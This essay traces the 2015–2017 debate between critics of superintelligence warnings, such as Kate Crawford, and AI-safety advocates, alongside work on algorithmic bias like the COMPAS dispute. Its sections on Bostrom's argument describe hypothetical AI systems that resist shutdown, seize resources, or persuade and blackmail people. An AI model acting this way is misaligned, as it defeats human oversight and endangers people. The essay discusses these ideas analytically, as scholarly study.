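# "AI's White Guy Problem" and the early ethics critique of superintelligence talk, 2015–2017

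## Superintelligence and algorithmic bias as public issues by mid-2016

*Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* is an opinion article by Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, which The New York Times published on 26 June 2016. Crawford argued that warnings about superintelligent machines distracted people from the sexism, racism and other discrimination already present in working software. Several writers made this criticism between 2015 and 2017, and people worried about superintelligence tried to answer it. Crawford's article became its best-known statement.

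Superintelligence and algorithmic bias were both fairly new to the general public in mid-2016. Philosophers and some computer scientists had raised concerns about superintelligence, and a few rich donors had begun to fund work on it. The concern about discrimination came from computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists who studied systems that companies and governments already used.

### Bostrom's argument

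A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intelligence that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Writers on the subject usually place it after artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of intellectual tasks. Neither existed in 2016. The AI of the time was narrow, meaning that each program did a specific task, such as playing chess or transcribing speech.

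The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, described in 1965 how general AI might lead to superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, took up Good's idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that such a machine posed an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

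The argument rests on two claims, which the policy researcher Miles Brundage set out in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book. The "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, because intelligence in Bostrom's sense is skill at reaching goals and includes no tendency to pick good ones. Someone as clever as Einstein could want only to count blades of grass. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. An agent with almost any final goal will do better if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged, improves its abilities and acquires resources.

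Together these mean that a harmless-sounding goal can be dangerous in a capable enough machine. Bostrom's standard example, which he repeated in a September 2014 interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), is a superintelligence whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It would have reason to get rid of people, since they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. It could also use the atoms in their bodies. The danger comes from a goal that leaves out nearly everything the machine's designers care about, not from malice.

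Patching the goal is harder than it looks. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, considers the obvious repair of asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. Each recount makes success slightly more probable, so the machine has an incentive to keep counting and, in the extreme case, to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

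How much time people would have to notice and correct a mistake depends on how fast the machine improves. Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of doing so. At first the developers supply the effort. Past a "crossover point", the system supplies most of it, and it supplies more as it gets smarter. If that effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence while the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and one project could pull far ahead of the others.

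Several people who took the book seriously doubted this part, and Brundage collected their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" names many separate mental skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on controlling advanced AI, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding reliably speeds up a technology's development. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thought exponentially growing complexity might stall AI's progress. These objections challenge the speed of the process and the idea of a single winner. They don't resolve the problem of badly specified goals, although a slower process would give people more chances to fix them.

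Bostrom's argument does not depend on when human-level machine intelligence arrives. He reported surveys in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of it by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, but he thought the experts had put too little weight on later dates. He argued that nobody knew how to specify a safe goal, that finding out could take a long time, and that the work had to be finished before the machine arrived. Brundage complained that newspaper pieces "debunking" the worry by listing the weaknesses of current AI missed this point entirely. Crawford's article described Bostrom and Elon Musk as warning about "the singularity", a word Bostrom rejects in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* because of its techno-utopian associations.

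### The open letter, Musk's gift and OpenAI

Bill Gates and Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book, and Burden thinks the publicity may have helped bring in the research and funding that followed. Much of that passed through the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit founded in 2014 whose president was the physicist Max Tegmark. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it held a private conference in San Juan, without journalists. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economy, on how and when human-level AI might come, and on law and ethics. Musk and Bostrom spoke in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who would write with Crawford the following year, gave the opening talk on AI and the law.

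An open letter came out of the conference. By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The number of signatures later passed 8,000. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and the three founders of DeepMind all signed, so the letter had support from prominent AI researchers. Its wording was mild. The text, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls", and does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction".

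However, a longer paper with the same title, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), gives examples of the research the signatories had in mind. Its long-term half covers machines that resist being switched off, machines that rewrite themselves, and the intelligence explosion. Russell and colleagues justify this research by comparing it to insurance. A homeowner who thinks a fire unlikely still buys a policy, and a non-negligible chance that general AI will succeed is likewise enough to justify a modest research budget. The short-term half covers unemployment, inequality, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It notes that income gaps caused by automation might fall along lines of race, class and gender. The paper does not mention discrimination by the algorithms themselves among its topics, though these were offered as examples, not a complete list.

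Musk's gift of $10 million to the institute became public on 15 January 2015. Most of it was for technical research, with the remainder for economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER 2015). The institute set aside about $6 million for a first round of grants, to be paid at $2 million a year over three years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that had just made AI risk one of its priorities, added $1,186,000 because it judged that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, bringing the total to a little over $7 million. On 1 July the institute named 37 winning teams from nearly 300 applicants and kept the last $4 million of Musk's gift for later, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.

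One of the awards went to MIRI for work on keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values, and three funded methods for machines to learn people's preferences by watching them. Bostrom's institute and its Cambridge counterpart received £1 million between them, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Others funded a project on AI systems that explain their decisions, a study of AI's economic effects and another on human control of weapons. Crawford wrote that the warnings had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She was about right on the scale, but her description is less accurate if it suggests that all the money went to superintelligence.

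In December 2015 Musk, the investor Sam Altman and several AI researchers founded OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, with $1 billion in pledges. Its stated purpose was to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole. Altman had called Bostrom's book the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the open letter while at Google, became research director. OpenAI differed from everything the institute had funded because its founders meant to build advanced AI as well as study its safety.

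### How training data produces bias

Software can discriminate without superintelligence or a prejudiced programmer. In machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, programmers give a computer a large set of past cases with known outcomes instead of writing the decision rule themselves. A learning algorithm adjusts a mathematical formula until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible, and people then apply the formula to new cases. "Accuracy" means agreement with the past outcomes, so if those include unfair decisions, a formula that reproduces them counts as a success.

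The philosopher Peter Asaro gave a simple example in Public Seminar. A company wants software to suggest salaries for new employees, so it supplies its past salaries. Women have tended to earn less than men, and women of color less than white women. The software continues this pattern by suggesting a lower salary for a woman than for a man with the same qualifications, even though nobody programmed it to do so.

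Deleting the column marked "sex" does not solve this. A first name, a career break or a previous job title carries much of the same information, and the algorithm will use whatever helps it match past salaries. Deleting the column also makes the problem harder to check for, because an auditor needs it to compare the offers made to men and women.

Bias can also arise when past decisions were fair but the data overrepresent one group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the photographs used to train a face-recognition program show light-skinned people and 10% show dark-skinned people, and that the program errs on 2% of light-skinned faces and 20% of dark-skinned ones. Its overall error rate on the same mix of faces is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. A developer who looks only at that figure would miss the much higher error rate for dark-skinned people. Training the program to minimize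 total error also favors the larger group, because a small improvement for that group reduces the total more than an equal improvement for the smaller one.

Problems also arise from the choice of what to predict. An employer may want to find "good workers", but no database records who they are. The employer might have performance reviews, so the software learns to predict those, along with any favoritism of the managers who wrote them. Like the paperclip machine, it pursues a measurable stand-in for what people wanted. Russell and colleagues gave a household example in their paper, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible, which dumps its dirt on the floor and collects it again. But Bostrom's machine is dangerous because it is enormously capable and resists correction, whereas the salary program is modest software that its owners could withdraw tomorrow if they knew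 it was unfair and cared.

Researchers were working on these problems well before Crawford's article. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organized the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT-ML) in December 2014, alongside a major machine-learning conference. Legal scholars and social scientists took part, along with computer scientists who tried to define fairness precisely enough to measure it. Crawford belonged to this community. For the 2016 workshop at New York University, she, Barocas and three co-authors wrote a paper on the ethics of AI systems that experiment on their users, trying different choices to learn from the reactions. An annual conference on the same themes began in 2018. Asaro treats this work on "data justice" or "algorithmic justice" as a thread of AI ethics with origins separate from the literature on superintelligence.

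### The White House workshops

The two concerns came together in Washington on 3 May 2016, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced four public workshops on AI. In *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, the business reporter Darrow (2016) took this as a sign that the topic had become prominent. The official announcement, which Robohub reprinted, said the workshops were to "spur public dialogue" on AI, identify its challenges and opportunities, and contribute to a public report later that year. Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer who wrote it, named risks "from jobs and the economy to safety and regulatory questions", a passage FedScoop quoted. The law blog Inside Privacy's summary mentions both job losses and the difficulty of predicting and controlling AI.

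The series opened in Seattle on 24 May with a workshop on law and governance. Three more followed, on AI for social good (Washington, 7 June), safety and control (Pittsburgh, 28 June), and the near-term social and economic effects of AI (New York, 7 July). The office also asked for written comments, and Felten and Lyons (2016) published the 161 it received from individuals, academics, non-profits and companies. One came from MIRI. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) welcomed the resulting government report, which appeared on 12 October and whose recommendations included research on longer-term AI.

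Crawford took part in the first and last events of the series. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), she spoke in Seattle along with Calo and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had signed the 2015 open letter. The New York event, which she co-chaired, was the first AI Now symposium. The AI Now Institute, which grew out of it, describes a closed workshop of 100 experts on inequality, labor, ethics and healthcare, followed by an evening open to the public. Crawford and five colleagues then wrote a 25-page report on the subject for the White House office. Her New York Times article appeared during the series, two days before the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control and eleven days before the symposium.

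## Crawford's case that fear of superintelligence distracts from present harms

In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford dismissed the warnings about superintelligence as "hand-wringing" and a "distraction", and wrote that biased algorithms may already be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the courts. In a passage quoted by the blog Boing Boing, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that perhaps for them the biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator". She added that for people who already faced marginalization or bias, "the threats are here".

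Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems already in use discriminate.
2. The harm falls mostly on people with little power.
3. The loudest voices on superintelligence are affluent white men, who bear little of this harm.
4. Attention to superintelligence comes at the expense of attention to this harm.
5. So the public debate has its priorities wrong.

By calling fear of superintelligence a distraction, Crawford claims that it draws attention away from present harms. That claim would support her conclusion even if the people worried about superintelligence were representative of humanity. Her claim about who speaks explains how a debate could go wrong, since people tend to notice the dangers that could reach them. However, rich people can also be right about a danger.

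Neither claim rules out superintelligence. A reader could accept all five lines and still expect it by 2075. Crawford put present harms first because they are already happening, while the danger from superintelligence may never come. That reason is enough only if the future danger is also fairly small, very unlikely or too distant for anyone to do useful work on it yet.

### The COMPAS dispute

Boing Boing's summary of the harms Crawford described begins with racist sentencing. The main evidence for this harm was a study of COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published the study in May 2016, a month before Crawford's article.

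Most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and the software turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10. Race is not one of the inputs, as *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept those from the pretrial stage and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results for the black and white defendants with two years of records:

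| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated higher risk (false positives) | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| New arrest | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, rated low risk (false negatives) | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, new arrest | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Among those who were, white defendants were much more likely to have been rated low-risk.

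Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the test was unbiased because a rating meant about the same thing for both groups. About 60% of the people rated higher risk were arrested again, whether they were black or white. The company dismissed ProPublica's error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner". ProPublica stood by them and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how often people with a given rating reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting the wrong rating. These are percentages of different groups, and they are easy to mix up. ProPublica did so in the same reply when it wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, although the figure for that group is 37%.

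Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right, as an invented example shows. Two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second will reoffend. A score flags 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second, and 60% of the flags in each group are correct. In the first group, the score wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, or 40%. In the second, it wrongly flags 12 of the 70 who do not reoffend, or 17%. Northpointe would report that the score is equally reliable for both groups, while ProPublica would report that people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group.

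Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general formula:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. In the example, v is 60% and m is 40% for both groups, so the whole difference in false positive rates comes from p. If p differs and v is the same, the two groups cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same m. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 17% while keeping v at 60% would mean flagging about 21 people instead of 50, and the score would then miss 37 of the 50 reoffenders.

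In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance was unavoidable once the ratings were equally reliable. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They asked that a score mean the same thing in each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and that non-reoffenders do too. Whether the scores come from software or human judges, all three conditions can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the prediction is perfect.

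This weakens the claim that careless or prejudiced programmers caused the disparity in COMPAS, because a judge working without the software would produce a similar disparity if their predictions were equally reliable for both groups. The disparity can still do harm. Chouldechova showed that when a higher-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, the average gap in penalties between two groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in their chances of getting the rating. If the rating added a year in jail, then at Broward's rates, among defendants who were not going to reoffend, the average black defendant would serve about two and a half months more than the average white defendant.

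Both sides also counted arrests rather than crimes, a problem the proofs do not address. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, Crawford objected that COMPAS relied on historical crime data from a country with a long history of racist policing. If the police are more likely to arrest a black person than a white person for the same conduct, the gap between 51% and 39% overstates the gap in offending. A score could then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still exaggerate the danger from black defendants. No statistical method seems able to correct this using the arrest data alone, because those data do not record the crimes that the police missed.

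Arrest data alone cannot show how large this effect is, but researchers have checked other parts of ProPublica's work. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive rates. Among defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history, ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher-risk rating. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) puts black people's scores 12% to 19% above those of otherwise similar people. Since the software isn't given defendants' race, such a gap has to come from answers that correlate with race. The size of the gap should be treated with some caution, because the two analyses disagree about Hispanic defendants, whose scores were 5% to 9%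 too high in the 2026 work but lower than white defendants' in ProPublica's.

Courts could choose equal error rates instead. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* describes how Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. The higher-risk rating was then right 69% of the time for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so it no longer meant the same thing for both groups. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes a compromise in which the underlying scores mean the same thing for both groups and only the recommended labels have equal error rates. Broward County told ProPublica that it had changed nothing. According to Criminal Legal News' *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in July 2016 against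 Eric Loomis, who had challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing, and the US Supreme Court declined to review the case a year later.

### The comment in Nature

Crawford made a fuller case in October 2016 with Ryan Calo, the law professor who had spoken at the Puerto Rico conference. Their Nature article, *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), came out the day after the White House report. They had helped organize the workshops behind that report, and they were struck that hospitals and courts were using AI although there was no agreed method for assessing its lasting effects on people.

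The comment is more careful than the newspaper article. Crawford and Calo accepted that AI would not necessarily make worse decisions than people and might help to reduce human prejudice. They also extended the blame to AI researchers, many of whom, they wrote, thought talk of a singularity premature yet supported putting relatively untested systems into social institutions. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

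Crawford and Calo described three existing responses to worries about AI, which they considered valuable but insufficient. In one, "deploy and comply", a company releases a system, follows the law and industry practice, and fixes problems that attract attention. Google changed its image-recognition software in 2015 after the software labeled a black couple as gorillas. Facebook made an exception to its rules after an outcry over its removal of a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Such fixes come after the harm, and only when enough people complain. Crawford and Calo also mentioned the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others had just formed, but worried that companies could still test their systems on the public without sustained research into the effects.

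"Values in design" starts earlier. Designers identify the people a product will affect, use focus groups and similar methods to learn what they care about, and build those values into the product. Crawford and Calo wanted AI developers to do more of this. But the approach usually assumes someone will build the system, so it gives less help in deciding whether to build it at all, or whether a prototype is too unreliable for a hospital.

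Crawford and Calo's last category was thought experiments, which included superintelligence and the trolley problem. The trolley problem, which dates from 1967, describes a person who can let a runaway trolley hit five workers or divert it toward one. Commentators had applied it to self-driving cars that might have to choose whom to hit. Crawford and Calo objected that this question leaves out most of what a city needs to decide, such as how safe the cars must be before they are allowed on the road, how they will affect congestion and jobs, and whether the money would be better spent on public transport.

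This is a good objection to the trolley problem, but it applies poorly to superintelligence. The usefulness of a trolley problem doesn't depend on whether anyone ever meets a runaway trolley. Bostrom, however, was making a claim about what could actually happen, and answering it means arguing that the outcome is unlikely, distant or preventable. Crawford and Calo did not argue this, and instead treated the "robot apocalypse" as another narrow frame.

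### Social-systems analysis

Crawford and Calo proposed a "social-systems analysis" that considers all the possible effects of an AI system on all parties, at every stage from conception through design and deployment to regulation. It would draw on law, sociology, anthropology and philosophy as well as computer science. Analysts would ask how differences in wealth and access to services had shaped the training data, who benefits and who bears the risks, and whether the people affected can question a decision. Crawford and Calo pointed out that wealthy investors expect an explanation of decisions about their money, while poor loan applicants often never learn why a lender refused them.

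One of their examples was the Chicago police, who used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. Crawford and Calo called the results "heat maps", but the study they cited, *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), evaluated a list of 426 names. The police department sent the list to district commanders in 2013 and let them decide what to do about the people on it. Saunders and colleagues found that the listed people were no less likely to become victims of a shooting than similar people who were not on the list, and that the city had no fewer homicides than expected. The listed people were, however, more likely than the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. Crawford and Calo suggested asking residents about policing in their neighborhoods and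 weighing the police data against the answers. They also asked whether the department used similar methods to predict which officers would commit misconduct.

The list later became a much larger surveillance system. By July 2018 it had scores for 399,412 people, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor traffic offense, got a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrests did not. Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and the department shared them with the county sheriff and sometimes with prosecutors. Senior staff wrongly told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. The scores were not updated from August 2016 until January 2019. One district commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were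 gang members or associates, but the department's data confirmed this for only 16%. The police ended the program in November 2019.

Most of these faults lay in who could see the scores, what officers believed about them and how long the department kept them, rather than in the algorithm. A test of predictive accuracy would have missed nearly all of them. Chicago is the strongest support for Crawford and Calo's proposal, although most of the evidence arrived after they wrote. They also asked how surveillance affects the relationship between doctor and patient. Their example was AiCure, an app that tracks whether patients take their medication and sends the records to their doctors. Crawford had also co-written a law review article on monitoring employees, *Limitless Worker Surveillance*.

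Their medical example about prediction needs a correction. They wrote that a program for predicting complications of pneumonia "instructed doctors to send patients with asthma home". The story comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, which describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the others as outpatients. One of the programs learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that followed the rule would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

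But no doctor received that instruction. The researchers noticed the rule because they could read the program's rules. They then decided against using their most accurate model, a neural network, on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma error, but they could not read the network's reasoning and so could not tell what other errors it contained. The case still supports Crawford and Calo's main point, because nobody could explain the pattern without knowing how the hospitals treated asthma. It also shows computer scientists finding and fixing such a problem with a fairly technical remedy, a model that people can read.

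A practical weakness of social-systems analysis is that considering "all the possible effects" on "all parties" gives an analyst no place to stop. Crawford and Calo asked good questions but offered no procedure for weighing the answers, and they did not say who would have the power to cancel a system that did badly. Taken literally, their definition would also cover the long-term effects of much more capable machines.

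### The AI Now Institute

Crawford and Calo asked governments, foundations and companies to pay for much more of this research. Some of it was already under way. Crawford wrote the 2016 AI Now report with Meredith Whittaker, Madeleine Clare Elish, Solon Barocas and two others after the New York symposium. It dealt with the social and economic effects of AI "in the near-term". The Nature comment cites it for the point that ordinary people have no power to demand explanations.

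Crawford and Whittaker turned the project into a permanent center at New York University, which celebrated its launch on 15 November 2017, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. Crawford described it as the first university institute devoted to the social implications of AI. It involved six parts of the university, including law, business, engineering and social science, much as the Nature comment had recommended.

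A month before the launch, *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) covered labor and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance. Its recommendations included better records of how developers create and maintain training data, and research on bias that goes beyond "a narrowly technical approach". Crawford repeated the second point in her 2018 podcast, saying there was "no quick technical fix to bias". She also said interest in the subject had surged over the previous 18 months, and that the heads of Microsoft and Google's AI division and a co-founder of DeepMind had recently named fairness and bias as key challenges for the next five years.

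## How safety advocates answered, 2016–2017

The day after Crawford's article appeared, the Future of Life Institute, which had distributed Musk's money, published a post agreeing with much of it. The post, *The Challenge of Diversity in the AI World* (Scherer 2016), was by Matt Scherer, who wrote a blog on AI and the law. He recalled an AI conference where all of the 15 or so speakers on the first day were men. When two women finally joined a panel, the two men on it spent twenty minutes arguing with each other. He cited a Bloomberg report that 86.3% of attendees at the previous year's NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, were male. He accepted that narrow training data produce biased software. He also suspected that the field's lack of diversity had shaped its whole idea of intelligence, and he wanted the White House to look at who does AI research as well as the research itself.

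Scherer agreed with Crawford about discrimination and about who builds AI, but he left out her claim that fear of superintelligence is a distraction. Her sentence on inequality includes that claim, and he quoted only the part that follows it. He was giving his own opinion, not the institute's.

Ariel Conn, who wrote for the institute, had come closer to an answer ten days before Crawford's article. *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016) reported on the first two White House workshops, where many speakers wanted to put short-term problems ahead of general AI. Conn pointed out that the problems they discussed, such as opaque programs, biased data and software that behaves unexpectedly, would also have to be solved for general AI to go well. One team working on smarter traffic lights had at first forgotten pedestrians. That was a minor problem in an early version, but a similar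 omission in a much more capable system could kill people.

If Conn is right, attention to general AI need not take away from work on present harms, because some of the work helps with both. This is a good argument for research on transparency, which Crawford herself had called for at the first workshop. The argument is weaker for harms that have no technical fix. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Conn that police data are biased because the police patrol where they expect to find criminals, and that statistical methods can correct this only if the data vary enough. Even fully correcting the bias would not have settled who in Chicago could look up a person's score.

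### Etzioni's survey and the question of timing

Oren Etzioni, who had opened the White House series by saying there was plenty of time to deal with general AI, tried to support that view with data. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of significant work. The question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it. Eighty fellows replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never".

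Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September. He combined the last two groups and concluded that about 92% of the experts thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon, as BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reported. The article's subtitle said that few of the people who should know believed AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and lead author of the 2016 paper on research priorities, replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity, while Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered Bostrom saw at least a 15% chance that human-level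 machine intelligence would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. The two surveys were consistent on dates, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents had also put even a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni, who counted him among the people who saw no threat.

Dafoe and Russell mainly argued that a distant danger can still need work now. They wrote that by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. As a warning about expert confidence, they cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

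The climate comparison needs a further premise, that work done early will help. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already supplied it. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but that making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination. If that is right, safety work on a machine 30 years away should start immediately. But "more than 25 years" also covers much longer periods, and one of Etzioni's respondents commented "Centuries most likely." Researchers a century later would know far more about the machines they had to control. Rutherford's mistake shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is possible, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. Dafoe and Russell showed that Etzioni's survey did not justify dismissing the danger, but they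 did not show that work in 2016 would reduce it.

In his response, which the magazine printed below theirs, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said all three of them wanted claims about AI risk to rest on data and thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom. He wrote that "time will tell" on their remaining differences, but did not defend his inference from "more than 25 years" to "no threat".

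Etzioni and Crawford both wanted less talk of superintelligence, but for different reasons. Etzioni thought the worry came too early. He told Scientific American, in *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, that AI had a long way to go before people should worry about handing the world over to it. He also complained that gloomy predictions ignored AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Crawford objected to injustice in systems already in use, and she made no forecast. Even if Dafoe and Russell were right on every point against Etzioni, that would not answer her concerns about who was being harmed and whose views were heard.

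### Cegłowski's talk and the reply from MIRI

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, combined doubts about superintelligence with a concern much closer to Crawford's. In *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk he gave in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, he described two ways to judge a strange but persuasive claim. In his example, people in robes come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. A listener can take the "inside view" and examine their reasons, or take the "outside view" and conclude from their robes, remote compound and speaking in unison that they are a cult, even if their arguments seem irrefutable.

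Cegłowski objected both to the argument for superintelligence and to its effect on the people who believe it. He argued that intelligence does not bring control over others, giving the example that Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier. He also argued that AI was improving because companies fed huge amounts of data into fairly simple programs, which had no way to redesign themselves. As for the believers, he said that if they think trillions of future lives are at stake, no other problem seems worth working on. He had heard similar reasoning under communism, where the promise of a better world excused the lack of basic comforts. He quoted Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who worried that a "predominantly male gang of kids, mostly white" was building AI in the hope that it would spare them the mess of politics.

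Cegłowski argued that anyone who thinks more data will lead to general AI has a reason to support surveillance, because it collects as much data as possible in as raw a form as possible. Google was then introducing a home assistant with a microphone. Cegłowski ended the talk by saying that the pressing questions were how people could use machine learning to exploit one another and how it changed power relationships. He said that the industry had built a "system of social control" and that the people running it were "distracted by a crazy idea".

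Crawford had worried mainly about the attention of the public and donors, while Cegłowski worried about the attention of the people who build the technology. He thought their belief in superintelligence could make present harms worse by giving them another motive for surveillance. He compared them to atomic scientists so absorbed in whether their bomb would ignite the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. The comparison is good, but it does not support ignoring the larger danger. As Cegłowski had explained at the start of his talk, the Los Alamos physicists did check whether the atmosphere would burn, and they were right to. They could check because they understood the relevant physics, whereas nobody had comparable laws for machine intelligence.

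Matthew Graves answered for MIRI in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. He wrote that a program would not need a body to get a cat into a carrier, because it could hire someone over the internet. People are also easier to persuade, pay or blackmail than cats. He granted that current AI might well be unable to improve itself, but said that starting work now did not imply that smarter machines were imminent. Graves distrusted the outside view because it works equally well against unusual ideas that are correct. Someone who judged the Wright brothers by the long history of people who wrongly thought they could fly would have been wrong. But Cegłowski had turned to the outside view because he knew how easily he could be persuaded. Late-night radio shows about conspiracies had once convinced him that a UFO was about to abduct him, and he said that reading about superintelligence gave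 him the same feeling. Graves conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem", and good arguments are least reliable when their predictions are hard to test.

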